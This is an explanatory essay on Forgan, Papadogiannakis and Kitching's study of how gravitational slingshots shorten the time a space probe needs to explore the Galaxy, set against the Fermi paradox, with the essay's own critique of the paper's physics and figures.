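# Forgan, Papadogiannakis and Kitching on Slingshot Probes and the Time Needed to Explore the Galaxy

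## Why the Fermi paradox depends on travel time

Forgan, Papadogiannakis and Kitching (2012), in *The Effect of Probe Dynamics on Galactic Exploration Timescales*, asked how long one civilisation would need to explore the Milky Way with space probes, and how much that time changes if a probe gains speed from the gravity of the stars it passes. In their simulations, these flybys cut a single probe's travel time by up to a factor of a hundred. All three were at the University of Edinburgh when they posted the paper in December 2012, and the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* published it the next year. Their probe travels alone and never copies itself. Nicholson and Forgan (2013) studied probes that do copy themselves in a follow-up, *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*.

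Astronomers care about this travel time because of the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the expectation that technological civilisations have arisen elsewhere and the lack of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. Radio searches have found no signals, but so far that is weak evidence. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, cite an estimate by which the search to date is like checking a small pool's worth of seawater for dolphins and concluding that the ocean has none. The absence of visitors is harder to explain, but how much harder depends on how long it takes to travel between the stars.

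### From "they are not here" to "they do not exist"

Michael Hart gave the argument its standard form in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975). He started from an observation he called Fact A: "There are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now." Hart reasoned that if other civilisations had arisen in the Galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and settled it, much as people settled the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist. Later writers usually extend Fact A to the whole Solar System, which is a bolder claim because a small dead probe among the asteroids could easily have escaped notice.

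Hart considered the possibility that other civilizations might be on their way but have not had time to arrive. To test this idea, he imagined humanity sending ships to the hundred nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, at a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c). Each colony later sends out ships of its own. If nobody pauses between trips, the frontier is roughly a sphere growing at 0.1c, and it passes through most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. Pauses as long as the voyages would about double that. Hart rounded up to 2 million years. The Galaxy is around 10 billion years old, which is 5,000 times as long. If others are still on their way, the first spacefaring species must have taken around 10 billion years to appear, and humans must then have followed within 2 million years. Hart thought this too remarkable a coincidence to accept.

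Fact A, the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth, seems a coincidence because the travel time is short. If crossing the Galaxy took 5 billion years, the Galaxy would be only two crossing times old. A second species could then easily arise before the first had reached it, and Fact A would need no special explanation.

Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, put the time needed to settle the Galaxy, usually called the Fermi–Hart timescale, at 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup> years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, which is long enough to settle the Galaxy between 45 and 4,500 times over. Ćirković also cites a median age of 6.4 billion years for Earth-like planets, nearly 2 billion more than the Earth's, so most potential settlers had a head start.

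In 1980, the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler reached Hart's conclusion by considering machines instead of colonists. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, summarizes it as "if they existed, they'd be here". He imagines one probe that copies itself at every stop. He writes that with present rockets it would take 40,000 years to reach the nearest star, and its descendants would occupy every star system in the Galaxy within 100 million years; at 0.1c they would need a few million. The 100-million-year figure does not fit the speed he assumes. A probe that takes 40,000 years to cover about four light-years moves at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and would need about a billion years to cross the 100,000 light-years of the Galaxy's disc. That is still less than a quarter of the Earth's age, so the error does not undermine his conclusion.

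A short travel time shows only that visitors could have come. To conclude that no other civilizations exist, Hart and Tipler must also assume that if there were any, at least one would have wanted to make the trip and its visit would have left something we would notice.

Hart replied to doubters that any explanation based on motive must hold for every civilisation at all times. The inhabitants of a planet of Vega might have preferred spiritual contemplation to space travel in 600,000 BC, but they could have changed their minds a thousand years later, and we can't infer from their preferences what anyone near Procyon or Altair would do. This argument is strong if the Galaxy has produced thousands of civilisations but much weaker if it has produced three, since all three might happen to stay at home. Hart himself allowed that a few civilisations may do so. Tipler argued that almost any goal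 would justify launching a probe. For example, a species that wants to make contact could launch one self-copying probe instead of beaming radio signals at star after star for thousands of years.

The evidence is the weaker part of the argument. Robert Freitas, an early designer of self-copying probes, objected in the 1980s that nobody had shown that aliens would launch probes, that the probes would be in the Solar System today, or that we would have spotted them. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues modelled part of this objection. In their model, settlements die out after a time, and geology slowly erases whatever a settlement on the ancient Earth might have left. For some parameter values, the Galaxy stays inhabited while the Earth goes unvisited for long enough to look untouched, so Fact A no longer proves that we are alone. This result does not depend on slow travel, since settlers in the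 same models fill the Galaxy well within its lifetime, even with conservative assumptions about their ships. A probe that only flies past leaves the least evidence, and Forgan and colleagues accept that such flybys would have no bearing on the paradox unless the probe dropped a beacon or some other artefact on the way.

### Probes that copy themselves

Hart's colonists may also be too slow. William Newman and Carl Sagan argued in 1981 that a long-lived civilisation must keep its population growth low, and would therefore spread so gradually that filling the Galaxy could take as long as the Galaxy has existed. Machines don't need population pressure to spread. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026), which extends the argument from the Galaxy to the Universe, treats colonists and machines separately for a similar reason. A living species settles worlds that suit it, but most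 of what makes a world inviting doesn't matter to a machine.

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds. Many authors call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on the theory of self-copying machines. Nicholson and Forgan describe a probe that reaches a star, looks for life and makes a copy of itself. Parent and copy then leave for different stars and repeat the process. Critics fear that such machines would mutate or prey on one another.

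A single probe that moved at 0.1c and took 50 years to get from each star to the next would need 5 trillion years to visit the Galaxy's 100 billion or so stars, several hundred times the age of the Universe. If the probes instead doubled in number at every stop, they would outnumber the stars after 37 doublings, which would take only 37,000 years even at 1,000 years per doubling. They could not have reached every star by then, because crossing the Galaxy at 0.1c takes a million years. The exploration time therefore depends mainly on this crossing time, which is the Galaxy's width divided by the probes' speed, and almost not at all on the number of stars.

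Stopping to build copies adds surprisingly little. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, assumed hops of length *h* at speed *v*, with a pause *T* at each stop for building the next generation. The frontier then advances at

*v*<sub>front</sub> = *h* / (*T* + *h*/*v*).

A probe travelling at 0.01c takes 10,000 years to cover 100 light-years. With a 1,000-year pause before the next flight, each hop takes 11,000 years, so the frontier moves at ten elevenths of the probes' speed and covers the Galaxy in about 10 million years.

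Self-replicating probes save time only when there are many stars to explore. In *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, Valdes and Freitas (1980) assumed that a probe would take 500 years to build a factory and another 500 to make each copy. Ordinary probes launched from home would then explore the nearest thousand or so stars faster. Beyond about a million stars, or 1,000 light-years, self-replicating probes would be faster whatever strategy the ordinary ones followed.

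Ćirković argues that the paradox would remain even if nobody could build a self-replicating probe, and he has a point, because Hart's colonies multiply too. But without probes or colonies that multiply, the first fleet would have to be very large.

### Fixed fleets at constant speed

Forgan and colleagues set out to improve on two sets of simulations that estimated how long probes would take to explore the Galaxy. In one of them, *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* (2007), Bjørk modelled the ring of the Galaxy that seems most suitable for life as about 260,000 regions of 40,000 stars each. A host probe flies to a region and releases four or eight sub-probes. Each sub-probe keeps to its own layer of the region and always heads for the nearest star that no probe has visited, flying past without stopping. After visiting all 40,000 stars, the sub-probes return to the host, which moves on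 to another region. All the probes travel at 0.1c, and exploring a region with eight sub-probes takes a few hundred thousand years.

Eight host probes, each with eight sub-probes, needed 292 million years to explore 10,000 regions, about 4% of the total. With 200 host probes, the time fell to 15.2 million years, again for those 10,000 regions rather than the whole Galaxy.

Bjørk called this horribly slow and suggested it as a solution to the paradox, since nobody would have had time to find us. That is fair for the small fleet of eight host probes, which at the same pace would need about 7.6 billion years to explore all 260,000 regions, longer than the Earth has existed. But 200 host probes would need only about 400 million years, less than a tenth of the Earth's age, so a civilisation could explore the galaxy in the time available by building more probes. Keeping them running may be harder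 than building them. No probe in the model breaks down, and Bjørk doubted that a real one would last even the roughly 100,000 years needed to explore a single region.

Cotta and Morales (2009), in *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes*, kept the 0.1c speed and the hosts with sub-probes, and worked on the routes. A probe that always goes to the nearest unvisited star tends to leave stragglers behind, and has to make long trips to collect them later. Cotta and Morales let sub-probes hand over their last stars to one another, and they rearranged pairs of legs wherever this shortened a tour. Exploration time dropped by slightly more than 10%. The size of the fleet made far more difference. They projected 3.1 billion years for eight hosts with eight sub-probes each to explore a quarter of the Galaxy's habitable zone, and 68 million years for 64 hosts with 64 each.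 (Nicholson and Forgan later quoted the 3.1 billion as 3 million, which is a slip.)

Cotta and Morales also asked how many civilisations could be exploring the Galaxy without our having encountered a probe. Each extra civilisation makes it less likely that all the probes have missed us, and they set their limit where that chance falls below 5%. If probes last 50 million years and a visit leaves traces for 1 million, the limit is roughly 300 to 1,200 civilisations sending out probes in any given million years. If the traces last 100 million years, it drops to between 4 and 16. The probes are the same in both cases, so the argument against a crowded Galaxy depends mostly on how long the evidence survives.

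In both models, a probe encounters thousands of stars and leaves each one at the same speed it arrived. Real spacecraft have used slingshots around planets to gain speed since the 1970s.

### How a flyby adds speed

A spacecraft can gain speed with almost no fuel by passing close behind a moving planet, a manoeuvre called a slingshot or gravity assist. Both Voyager spacecraft did this at Jupiter, which was as far as their launch rockets could take them. According to NASA's *A Gravity Assist Primer*, without the planet they would have fallen back and kept circling the Sun between the distances of Earth and Jupiter. Each spacecraft sped up as it fell towards Jupiter and slowed down as it climbed away, so relative to Jupiter it left at the same speed as it had arrived, but in a different direction. Relative to the Sun, it had gained a good deal of speed because the moving planet had pulled it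 along, and Jupiter had lost a minute amount of momentum.

NASA compares a gravitational slingshot to a tennis ball thrown at 30 miles per hour towards a train travelling towards the thrower at 50. The driver sees the ball arrive at 80 and bounce off at nearly 80, so someone on the platform sees it fly away at close to 130. The ball has gained nearly twice the train's speed, and twice is the most it can gain from one bounce. A parked train would have added no speed. A spacecraft can also lose speed by passing in front of a moving planet or moon, as the Galileo probe did at Jupiter's moon Io.

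Forgan and colleagues consider probes that slingshot around stars, as spacecraft have done around Jupiter. Stars move relative to one another as they orbit the centre of the Galaxy, so a probe that swings past one can leave faster relative to the Galaxy as a whole, and it keeps that extra speed on its way to the next star.

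## The authors' case: slingshots make one probe a hundred times faster

Many proposed solutions to the Fermi paradox concern what aliens want. According to the zoo hypothesis, for example, they know about the Earth and deliberately leave it alone. Forgan and colleagues set such ideas aside because nobody can test them, and looked for physical limits on contact. Earlier simulations had probes fly at a constant speed, and the team wanted to know how much that assumption mattered.

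### A million stars and one slow probe

Their model is a box of a million stars at a uniform density of one per cubic parsec (a parsec is 3.26 light-years). A cube with that many stars would be 326 light-years on each side. Each star has a velocity that imitates the rotation of the Galaxy, in which stars at different distances from the centre drift past one another. For convenience, the stars stay fixed in place, and the program uses their velocities only to calculate the slingshots.

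The Sun's real neighbourhood is emptier than the box. Bjørk used a density of about 0.06 stars per cubic parsec, counting each binary as one star and leaving out the hottest, shortest-lived types. At that density the stars are about 2.5 times as far apart as in the box, so trips between them at any given speed would take about 2.5 times as long.

Under its own power, the probe can reach 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> of the speed of light, or 9 km/s. The authors chose this speed to resemble that of the Voyager spacecraft, although Voyager 1 is nearly twice as fast, at about 17 km/s according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *NASA's Voyager 1 probe is about to reach a distance* (2026). They also acknowledge that the Voyagers needed slingshots to reach their speed, so it is unclear how fast a probe could go with human engines alone. Both speeds are slow for interstellar travel. Voyager 1 left the Earth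 in 1977 and did not get one light-day away until 18 November 2026, according to Gohd's *1 light-day from Earth! NASA's Voyager 1 probe hits huge milestone* (2026). It will take about another 38,000 years to pass the red dwarf Gliese 445, at a distance of 1.7 light-years.

Forgan and colleagues want to compare their scenarios, and they argue that the probe's exact speed isn't very important for this because changing it would affect the times in every scenario in a similar way. When the spaceflight blog Centauri Dreams covered the preprint, one reader objected that slingshots multiply the probe's speed so much only because it starts out so slowly. The authors partly concede this, noting that boosts shrink as a probe gets faster.

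### Three ways to travel

In the *powered* scenario, the probe uses its engines to fly to the nearest unvisited star, brakes on arrival, and accelerates again towards the next. In the *slingshot* scenario, it visits the same stars in the same order but accelerates under its own power only once, at the start. After that it never brakes, and each star's gravity swings it towards the next. The authors assume that the probe uses negligible fuel for the small course corrections this requires.

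The *maxspeed* probe also uses slingshots, but it always heads for the unvisited star that offers the largest boost, no matter how far away it is. Such a star is moving quickly towards the one the probe is leaving.

None of these rules finds the best route. Finding the shortest path through a set of points is the travelling salesman problem, and no known method always solves it without the computing time becoming impractical as the number of points grows. Forgan and colleagues considered the computation prohibitive for so many stars and used simple rules instead.

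That was a little pessimistic for stars that don't move. Cotta and Morales had already pointed out that computers could find exact solutions for tens of thousands of points, and that even years of computing would be negligible compared with the voyage. The University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs* now lists tours of up to 119,614 stars that are proven to be the shortest. It also lists a tour of 2,079,471 stars, twice as many as in the box, that is at most 0.00074% longer than the shortest possible. The university's *1,331,906,450 Stars* gives a tour of 1.33 billion stars that is within 0.4% of the shortest.

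These tours minimise distance, which also minimises travel time for a probe with constant speed. A slingshot probe's quickest route may not be its shortest, and is harder to find, because the time it needs for each leg depends on the speed it has gained on all the previous ones.

### Where the boost comes from

Let **u**<sub>i</sub> be the probe's velocity relative to a star as it approaches, before the star's gravity affects it much, and let **u**<sub>f</sub> be its relative velocity after it has left. As with Voyager at Jupiter, the two velocities have the same magnitude, *u*, but their directions differ by the deflection angle δ.

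To find the probe's velocity relative to the Galaxy, we add the star's own velocity, **V**:

**v**<sub>i</sub> = **u**<sub>i</sub> + **V** before the flyby, and **v**<sub>f</sub> = **u**<sub>f</sub> + **V** after it.

When we subtract one from the other, **V** cancels, so the change in velocity is **u**<sub>f</sub> − **u**<sub>i</sub>. If we draw **u**<sub>i</sub> and **u**<sub>f</sub> as arrows from the same point, they form two equal sides of a triangle with the angle δ between them, and the third side is the change in velocity. A line that bisects δ cuts this triangle into two right-angled halves. Each has a hypotenuse of *u* and an angle of δ/2, so the side opposite that angle is *u* sin(δ/2). The full third side is twice as long:

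Δ*v* = 2*u* sin(δ/2).

For example, a probe that meets a star at 20 km/s and turns through 60 degrees changes its velocity by 20 km/s. If the star could turn it through 180 degrees, the change would be 40 km/s.

Forgan and colleagues describe Δ*v* as the increase in the probe's speed, but strictly it is the size of the change in velocity, which includes any change in direction. In NASA's example of the tennis ball and the train, a ball thrown at 30 miles per hour towards a train approaching at 50 bounces straight back at 130. Its speed rises by 100, but Δ*v* is 160 because the ball also reverses direction. If the train were parked, Δ*v* would be 60 and the ball would gain no speed. A probe gains the most speed when the flyby turns it towards the star's direction of motion.

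The probe in the slingshot scenario has little control over δ, because it must leave each star in the direction of the nearest unvisited one. Some flybys therefore help much more than others, and the boosts vary a lot from one run to the next. A probe can also use stars only to steer. Cartin (2013), in *Exploration of the local solar neighborhood I*, simulated probes that use gravity to turn from one nearby star to another, and left out any gain in speed.

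### A hundredfold saving

The authors ran each scenario 30 times, starting from a different star each time. The table gives the average time to visit all million stars and the time per star that this implies.

| Scenario | Total time (years) | Time per star (years) | Speed-up over powered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered | 4.51 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 45,100 | 1 |
| Slingshot | 3.99 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 399 | 113 |
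| Maxspeed | 1.99 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 19,900 | 2.3 |

The powered probe needs 45 billion years, more than three times the age of the Universe. With slingshots it covers the same route in 400 million years, so its average speed must be 113 times as high, or about 1,000 km/s. Chance differences between runs can't explain this gap, since the standard errors are below 0.1% of each average. Nicholson and Forgan also simulated a single probe, among 200,000 stars, and again found a factor of about 100. Their probe took roughly 10<sup>10</sup> years with engines and 10<sup>8</sup> years with slingshots.

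Slingshots help most towards the end. The powered probe's trips each take about the same time until fewer than roughly 100,000 stars remain unvisited, and then it has to make long trips to reach the rest. The slingshot probe makes the same trips, but by then it is going fast enough that the extra distance matters much less.

The absolute times look too short for the model as the paper describes it. At 9 km/s, a trip of 45,100 years covers about 0.41 parsecs. But if stars are scattered at random with an average of one per cubic parsec, the average distance from a star to its nearest neighbour is 0.55 parsecs, and no route can have a shorter average hop. Whatever causes the discrepancy should affect the powered and slingshot scenarios in much the same way, because the probe follows the same route in both.

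Maxspeed does surprisingly badly, given that its boosts are up to 2.5 times as large as those in the slingshot scenario. The probe loses time because it keeps choosing stars on the far side of the box. This would be expected if the stars' velocities imitate the Galaxy's rotation, since the stars that move fastest relative to each other then tend to be far apart. Crossing 100 parsecs at 9 km/s takes about 11 million years, while the powered probe's average trip takes 45,100 years. The crossings get quicker as the probe speeds up, but its larger boosts never make up for the extra distance, because a trip across the box is more than a hundred times as long as a typical hop between neighbours.

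Maxspeed is therefore weak evidence of how well a probe could do by planning for speed. A rule that weighed the boost against the distance might beat both slingshot scenarios, but the authors did not test one.

### From a million stars to the whole Galaxy

The Galaxy's 100 billion stars are 100,000 times as many as the box holds. To estimate how long one probe would need to visit them all, Forgan and colleagues assume that the time grows in proportion to the number of stars and shrinks in proportion to the probe's initial speed:

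*t*<sub>FH</sub> ≈ (3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> *c* / *v*) × (*N* / 10<sup>6</sup>) × *t*<sub>travel</sub>.

Here *t*<sub>FH</sub> is the Fermi–Hart timescale, *v* is the initial speed, *c* is the speed of light, *N* is the number of stars, and *t*<sub>travel</sub> is the total time from the table. At the original speed of 9 km/s, the formula gives 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> years with slingshots and 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> years with engines alone. The shorter time is almost 3,000 times the age of the Universe.

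A faster probe would only partly make up for the Galaxy's larger number of stars. A probe that starts at close to the speed of light is about 33,000 times as fast as one that starts at 9 km/s, but the Galaxy has 100,000 times as many stars as the box. Exploring it would therefore take three times as long as exploring the box did at 9 km/s. That is 1.2 billion years with slingshots and 135 billion with engines, or 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>11</sup> years in the paper's round numbers.

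The lower end of that range is impossible because it assumes that slingshots still make the probe 113 times faster when it is already moving at nearly the speed of light. The probe would have to travel at over 100 times the speed of light. The authors warn that boosts would be much smaller at high speeds. The upper end is more realistic, since even light would need more than 100 billion years to make 100 billion trips of over a light-year each. This strengthens their conclusion that a single probe cannot explore the Galaxy in anything like the time available, no matter how good its engines or navigation.

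Forgan and colleagues conclude that the Galaxy can be explored quickly only if probes can travel faster than light or if there are many of them. By their formula, a single slingshot probe would have to start at 12 times the speed of light to finish within 100 million years, the upper end of the usual range for the Fermi–Hart timescale. They consider many probes much more plausible, because faster-than-light travel would require exotic matter and energy sources, as well as technology far beyond ours.

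They estimate that 10<sup>11</sup> probes like Voyager, about one for every star, could explore the Galaxy in 10<sup>9</sup> years. They do not show the calculation, but a single probe moving at 9 km/s would take a similar time, 3.3 billion years, to cross the Galaxy's 100,000 light-years. Both times are longer than the usual Fermi–Hart timescale but shorter than the age of the Earth.

The authors point out that the world makes about 50 million cars a year. At that rate, building 100 billion probes would take 2,000 years, far less than the time the fleet would spend travelling. The comparison is fair as far as numbers go, but probes, unlike cars, would have to be launched out of the Solar System and still work after a billion years.

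### What this means for the paradox

The paper's abstract suggests that realistic trajectories tend "to strengthen Fermi's Paradox" because they make exploration quicker, but it is hard to see how this could apply to a single probe. In 10 billion years, roughly the age of the Galaxy, a powered probe would visit about 220,000 stars and a slingshot probe about 25 million. Even the slingshot probe would have only a 1 in 4,000 chance of having visited any particular star, so its absence here would not be surprising.

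Slingshots therefore strengthen the paradox only if they speed up fleets. Forgan and colleagues argue that they would, both for a fleet launched from one place and for probes that copy themselves on the way. But they say they don't yet know how much slingshots matter compared with the number of probes, and they planned the follow-up with Nicholson to find out.

Another problem is that a slingshot probe never stops. At 1,000 km/s, it would cross a region as wide as the Earth's orbit in less than four days, and anyone living there would notice it only if they were looking at the right time. The authors suggested beacons because flybys that leave no trace have no bearing on the paradox. But a probe that left a beacon at every star in the Galaxy would need 100 billion, and they acknowledge that making so many would be an industrial problem on a similar scale to building a fleet of probes.

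## Whether the speed gain survives scrutiny

The hundredfold saving needs a probe that flies at around 1,000 km/s and still turns towards the nearest unvisited star every time. These requirements conflict because the faster a probe passes a star, the less the star's gravity can bend its path.

### How sharply a star can turn a probe

A probe that flies past a star follows a hyperbola, and it turns more sharply the closer it gets. The star's surface sets the limit. Cartin derives the relation between speed, distance and deflection angle, and so does Gould (2022), in *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"*. For a probe that just grazes the surface, it becomes

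sin(δ/2) = 1 / (1 + 2*u*² / *u*<sub>esc</sub>²),

where *u* is the probe's speed relative to the star and *u*<sub>esc</sub> is the escape velocity, the speed it would need to leave the star's surface for good. Multiplying both sides by 2*u* gives the largest change in velocity that one flyby can produce:

Δ*v*<sub>max</sub> = 2*u* / (1 + 2*u*² / *u*<sub>esc</sub>²) = *u*<sub>esc</sub>² / (*u*<sub>esc</sub>² / 2*u* + *u*).

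Forgan and colleagues give the last expression in their paper. It is correct, although the units don't balance in the two formulas for the deflection angle that lead up to it.

The Sun's escape velocity is 618 km/s, according to the European Space Agency. A star like the Sun can therefore turn a 9 km/s probe by as much as 177 degrees, almost back the way it came. At 900 km/s the largest turn is 22 degrees, and at 3,000 km/s (0.01c) it is 2.4 degrees.

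In the paper, the slingshot probe flies exactly the same route as the powered one. But if the next star is equally likely to lie in any direction, gravity can turn a probe at 900 km/s towards only about 1 in 27 of its targets, and a probe at 3,000 km/s towards about 1 in 2,300. The probe's engines can't make up the difference, because a right-angled turn at 900 km/s takes a velocity change of about 1,270 km/s, of which gravity supplies at most 343 km/s and engines like the probe's about 9 km/s. Forgan and colleagues accept that the turning limit eventually caps the probe's speed, but they don't explain how the probe keeps to its route.

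The probe could give up the route and fly to the nearest star within reach. At 900 km/s, the reachable stars lie in a cone that covers about a twenty-seventh of the sky, so the nearest of them is typically three times (the cube root of 27) as far away as the nearest star in any direction. A probe that flies 100 times as fast over three times the distance needs about a thirty-third of the time per star. More speed doesn't help, because at 3,000 km/s the nearest reachable star is about 13 times as far away and the saving drops to a factor of 25. By this rough estimate, the turning limit alone cuts the paper's factor of 113 to about 30. Even 30 is too high towards the end of the tour, when the few stars left are seldom straight ahead.

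A probe that grazed a star would also overheat. Cartin limits the heat falling on it to 7 megawatts per square metre, about 5,000 times the strength of sunlight at the Earth. The probe must then stay almost three solar radii from the centre of a Sun-like star, which reduces the largest turn at 900 km/s from 22 degrees to less than 9. Red dwarfs are much dimmer and allow a closer pass, so at Proxima Centauri the largest turn is again about 22 degrees. Red dwarfs make up 73% of stars, according to Haqq-Misra and Fauchez's *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* (2022), so 22 degrees is a fair figure for most flybys. White dwarfs, the small, dense remnants of dead stars, can turn probes most sharply. Van Maanen's Star, one of the nearest, could turn the same probe through about 100 degrees.

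At one point the paper understates the boost a slingshot can give. It puts the largest boost from a Sun-like star at about 10<sup>-11</sup>c, or 3 millimetres per second, once the probe exceeds 0.01c. The paper's own formula gives 125 km/s at that speed, or 4 × 10<sup>-4</sup>c, about 40 million times as much. Nicholson and Forgan repeat the formula in their follow-up, but not the 10<sup>-11</sup>c figure.

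### Changing direction without gaining speed

Of that 125 km/s, hardly any is a gain in speed. Rica da Silva and Lemos (2007), in *Binary Collision Orbits and the Slingshot Effect*, give an equation that separates the two. For a probe much lighter than the star, it reads

*v*<sub>f</sub>² = *v*<sub>i</sub>² + 2*V*Δ*v* cos ψ,

where *v*<sub>i</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the probe's speeds relative to the Galaxy before and after the flyby, *V* is the star's speed, and ψ is the angle between the star's motion and the probe's change in velocity. If ψ is less than 90 degrees, the probe speeds up. If it is more, the probe slows down by the same rule.

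One flyby can add at most twice the star's speed, or 60 km/s for a star moving at 30 km/s, and only a complete reversal achieves this. A fast probe can turn only slightly, so it gains at most about 2*V* sin(δ/2), where *V* is the star's speed and δ is the angle of the turn.

The table applies these formulas to a star with the Sun's escape velocity that moves at 30 km/s.

| Probe's speed relative to the star (km/s) | Largest turn (degrees) | Largest change in velocity (km/s) | Largest gain in speed (km/s) |
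|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 177 | 18 | 18 |
| 100 | 144 | 190 | 57 |
| 437 | 60 | 437 | 30 |
| 900 | 22 | 343 | 11 |
| 3,000 | 2.4 | 125 | 1.2 |
| 30,000 | 0.024 | 13 | 0.013 |

Forgan and colleagues do not show whether their code treated Δ*v* as a gain in speed. If the code had added the largest possible Δ*v* to the probe's speed at every star, the probe would have passed the speed of light after about 120,000 of its million flybys, but the paper reports speeds of about 0.01c. So either the code handled direction correctly, or something in it limited the boosts at high speed. A limit as low as the misprinted 10<sup>-11</sup>c would have done this.

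The speed gain is also doubtful because the paper mentions no random stellar motions on top of the Galaxy's rotation. Stars near the Sun orbit the Galaxy's centre at roughly 230 km/s and a distance of about 8,000 parsecs, so rotation alone makes stars one parsec apart drift past each other at only about 0.03 km/s. The probe's speed relative to the stars around it could rise by at most that much from one star to the next. Getting from 9 to 900 km/s would take about 30,000 hops if every hop added speed. If gains and losses came at random, it would take roughly the square of that number, about a billion hops, and the box has only a million stars. A hundredfold increase therefore looks too large for the model as described.

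In the real Galaxy, neighbouring stars have random motions of around 30 km/s, which make it easier for a probe to gain speed. A probe that gained as much speed as possible from every flyby could go from 9 to 900 km/s in about 40 flybys, while one with random gains might need a few thousand. It is therefore physically possible to reach 900 km/s within a small part of a million-star tour, regardless of what the code did.

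### A slow start and no stops

The Centauri Dreams reader who objected to the probe's slow start added that even a crude nuclear drive could push it to 100 times that speed. Forgan and colleagues reply that the relative times matter more than the absolute ones.

That reply works only for slow probes. At 900 km/s, a probe with engines powerful enough to stop and start again at each star can fly straight to the nearest one. A slingshot probe at the same speed gains at most 11 km/s per flyby and has to travel about three times as far to a star it can reach, so it would take longer, though it would save a great deal of fuel. At 0.1c, the speed that Hart, Bjørk, and Cotta and Morales all assumed, a flyby changes the probe's velocity by at most 13 km/s, or 0.04%. It adds at most 13 metres per second to the probe's speed and barely bends its path.

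Faster probes need slingshots around objects that are denser and move faster than ordinary stars. Forgan and colleagues mention neutron stars and black holes, but warn that tidal forces could damage the craft. Gould calculates that a steel box 10 metres wide could come within about 600 kilometres of a black hole of five solar masses before the difference in gravity between its near and far sides tore it apart. If that black hole were in a tight orbit around the one at the Galaxy's centre, the craft could leave at 0.1c.

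Gould also suggests pairs of white dwarfs as hubs for travel within the Galaxy. Two white dwarfs that orbit each other at ten times their radius move at about 600 km/s, so they could throw a probe at roughly 0.002c. But gravitational waves would make such a pair merge within about 150,000 years, so the probe would have to be far away by then. Such hubs would suit long journeys better than a tour of every star.

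Other readers of Centauri Dreams asked what use a probe that never stops would be, and doubted that it would last long enough to reach its top speed. The powered probe could stay at each star for any length of time, so the comparison is partly between a probe that can stop to study a star and one that only flies past. At 900 km/s, the slingshot probe is moving at 100 times the speed its engines could cancel. It could slow down by using slingshots in reverse, but a flyby can't remove more speed than the best flyby adds, so this would take about 40 more stars.

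A probe with a reflective sail could use starlight to steer and brake. In *Optimized Trajectories to the Nearest Stars Using Lightweight High-Velocity Photon Sails*, Heller, Hippke and Kervella (2017) simulated a sail 316 metres across that weighs 86 grams and carries about one gram of instruments. It reaches Alpha Centauri A at 17,050 km/s and turns through 19 degrees, about 250 times as far as a Sun-like star's gravity alone could turn it. It loses about half its speed there and most of the rest at Alpha Centauri B, then goes into orbit around Proxima Centauri 121 years after leaving the Earth. The design assumes a graphene sail that reflects 99.99% of the light. If such a sail could be built, it would meet both objections, but the craft would be very different from the one Forgan and colleagues had in mind.

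### Stars that move

Like Bjørk, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues use a much lower density of stars than the box has. At their density of 0.08 stars per cubic parsec, trips between neighbouring stars are 2.3 times as long as in the box, with or without slingshots.

Fixing the stars in place is a more serious simplification. The powered probe's average trip lasts 45,000 years and covers about 1.3 light-years. In that time a star moving at 30 km/s travels 4.5 light-years, so the probe would usually miss its target unless it had aimed ahead. It could not stop there either, because its engines provide 9 km/s and Haqq-Misra and Fauchez use an average speed of 48 km/s for stars passing each other near the Sun. The slingshot probe has less trouble, since its trips last about 400 years and its target moves only 0.04 light-years. In the maxspeed scenario, a first trip across the box can take 11 million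 years, long enough for a star to travel more than three times the width of the box.

Forgan and colleagues say they kept the stars stationary to save computing time, and that this left out important effects. For instance, a star moving towards the probe shortens the trip. Nicholson and Forgan add that a star chosen for its velocity may be moving differently by the time the probe arrives.

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues did let the stars move, but they modeled settlers instead of a lone explorer. Only some systems are suitable for settlement. Each settled system, including new ones, can launch one ship per launch period, and the ship goes to the suitable unsettled system within range that it can reach soonest. The team simulated boxes of 10,000 suitable systems with random velocities and compared the results with formulas for how fast the frontier should advance.

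When suitable systems are plentiful, the ships' speed and the launch period determine how fast settlement spreads. When they are rare, a settlement has to wait until the motion of the stars brings one within range, and the settled stars themselves carry settlement across the Galaxy. The fastest of them move at about 100 km/s and would cross the Galaxy's 100,000 light-years in 300 million years. The paper treats this as an upper limit on the crossing time, however slow the ships are. The limit is rough because stars orbit the Galaxy's centre instead of flying straight across.

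They then asked whether the Galaxy would also have had time to fill up behind the frontier. Settlements, like self-replicating probes, need about 37 doublings to reach 100 billion, so the Galaxy would still be unfilled after 10 billion years only if each doubling took more than about 270 million years. If every system were suitable for settlement, doubling would be that slow only if ships had a range of less than 0.07 light-years. Even with ships travelling at 30 km/s, about as fast as today's interplanetary probes, crossing and filling the Galaxy takes around a billion years or less.

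Haqq-Misra and Fauchez reach a similar result by counting waves of settlement. If settlers always wait for a star to come close, 35 waves could settle the whole Galaxy in 2 billion years with no hop longer than 0.22 light-years. They assume that each passing star is still unsettled, which becomes less likely as the Galaxy fills up. Both results weaken slow travel as an explanation for Fact A, because the motion of the stars covers much of the distance and settlers don't need slingshots.

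But a Galaxy that has been crossed need not stay full. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues let settlements die after an average lifetime *T*<sub>s</sub>. If each one launches a ship every *T*<sub>l</sub> years on average, the settled fraction of suitable systems levels off at

*X* = 1 − *T*<sub>l</sub> / *T*<sub>s</sub>.

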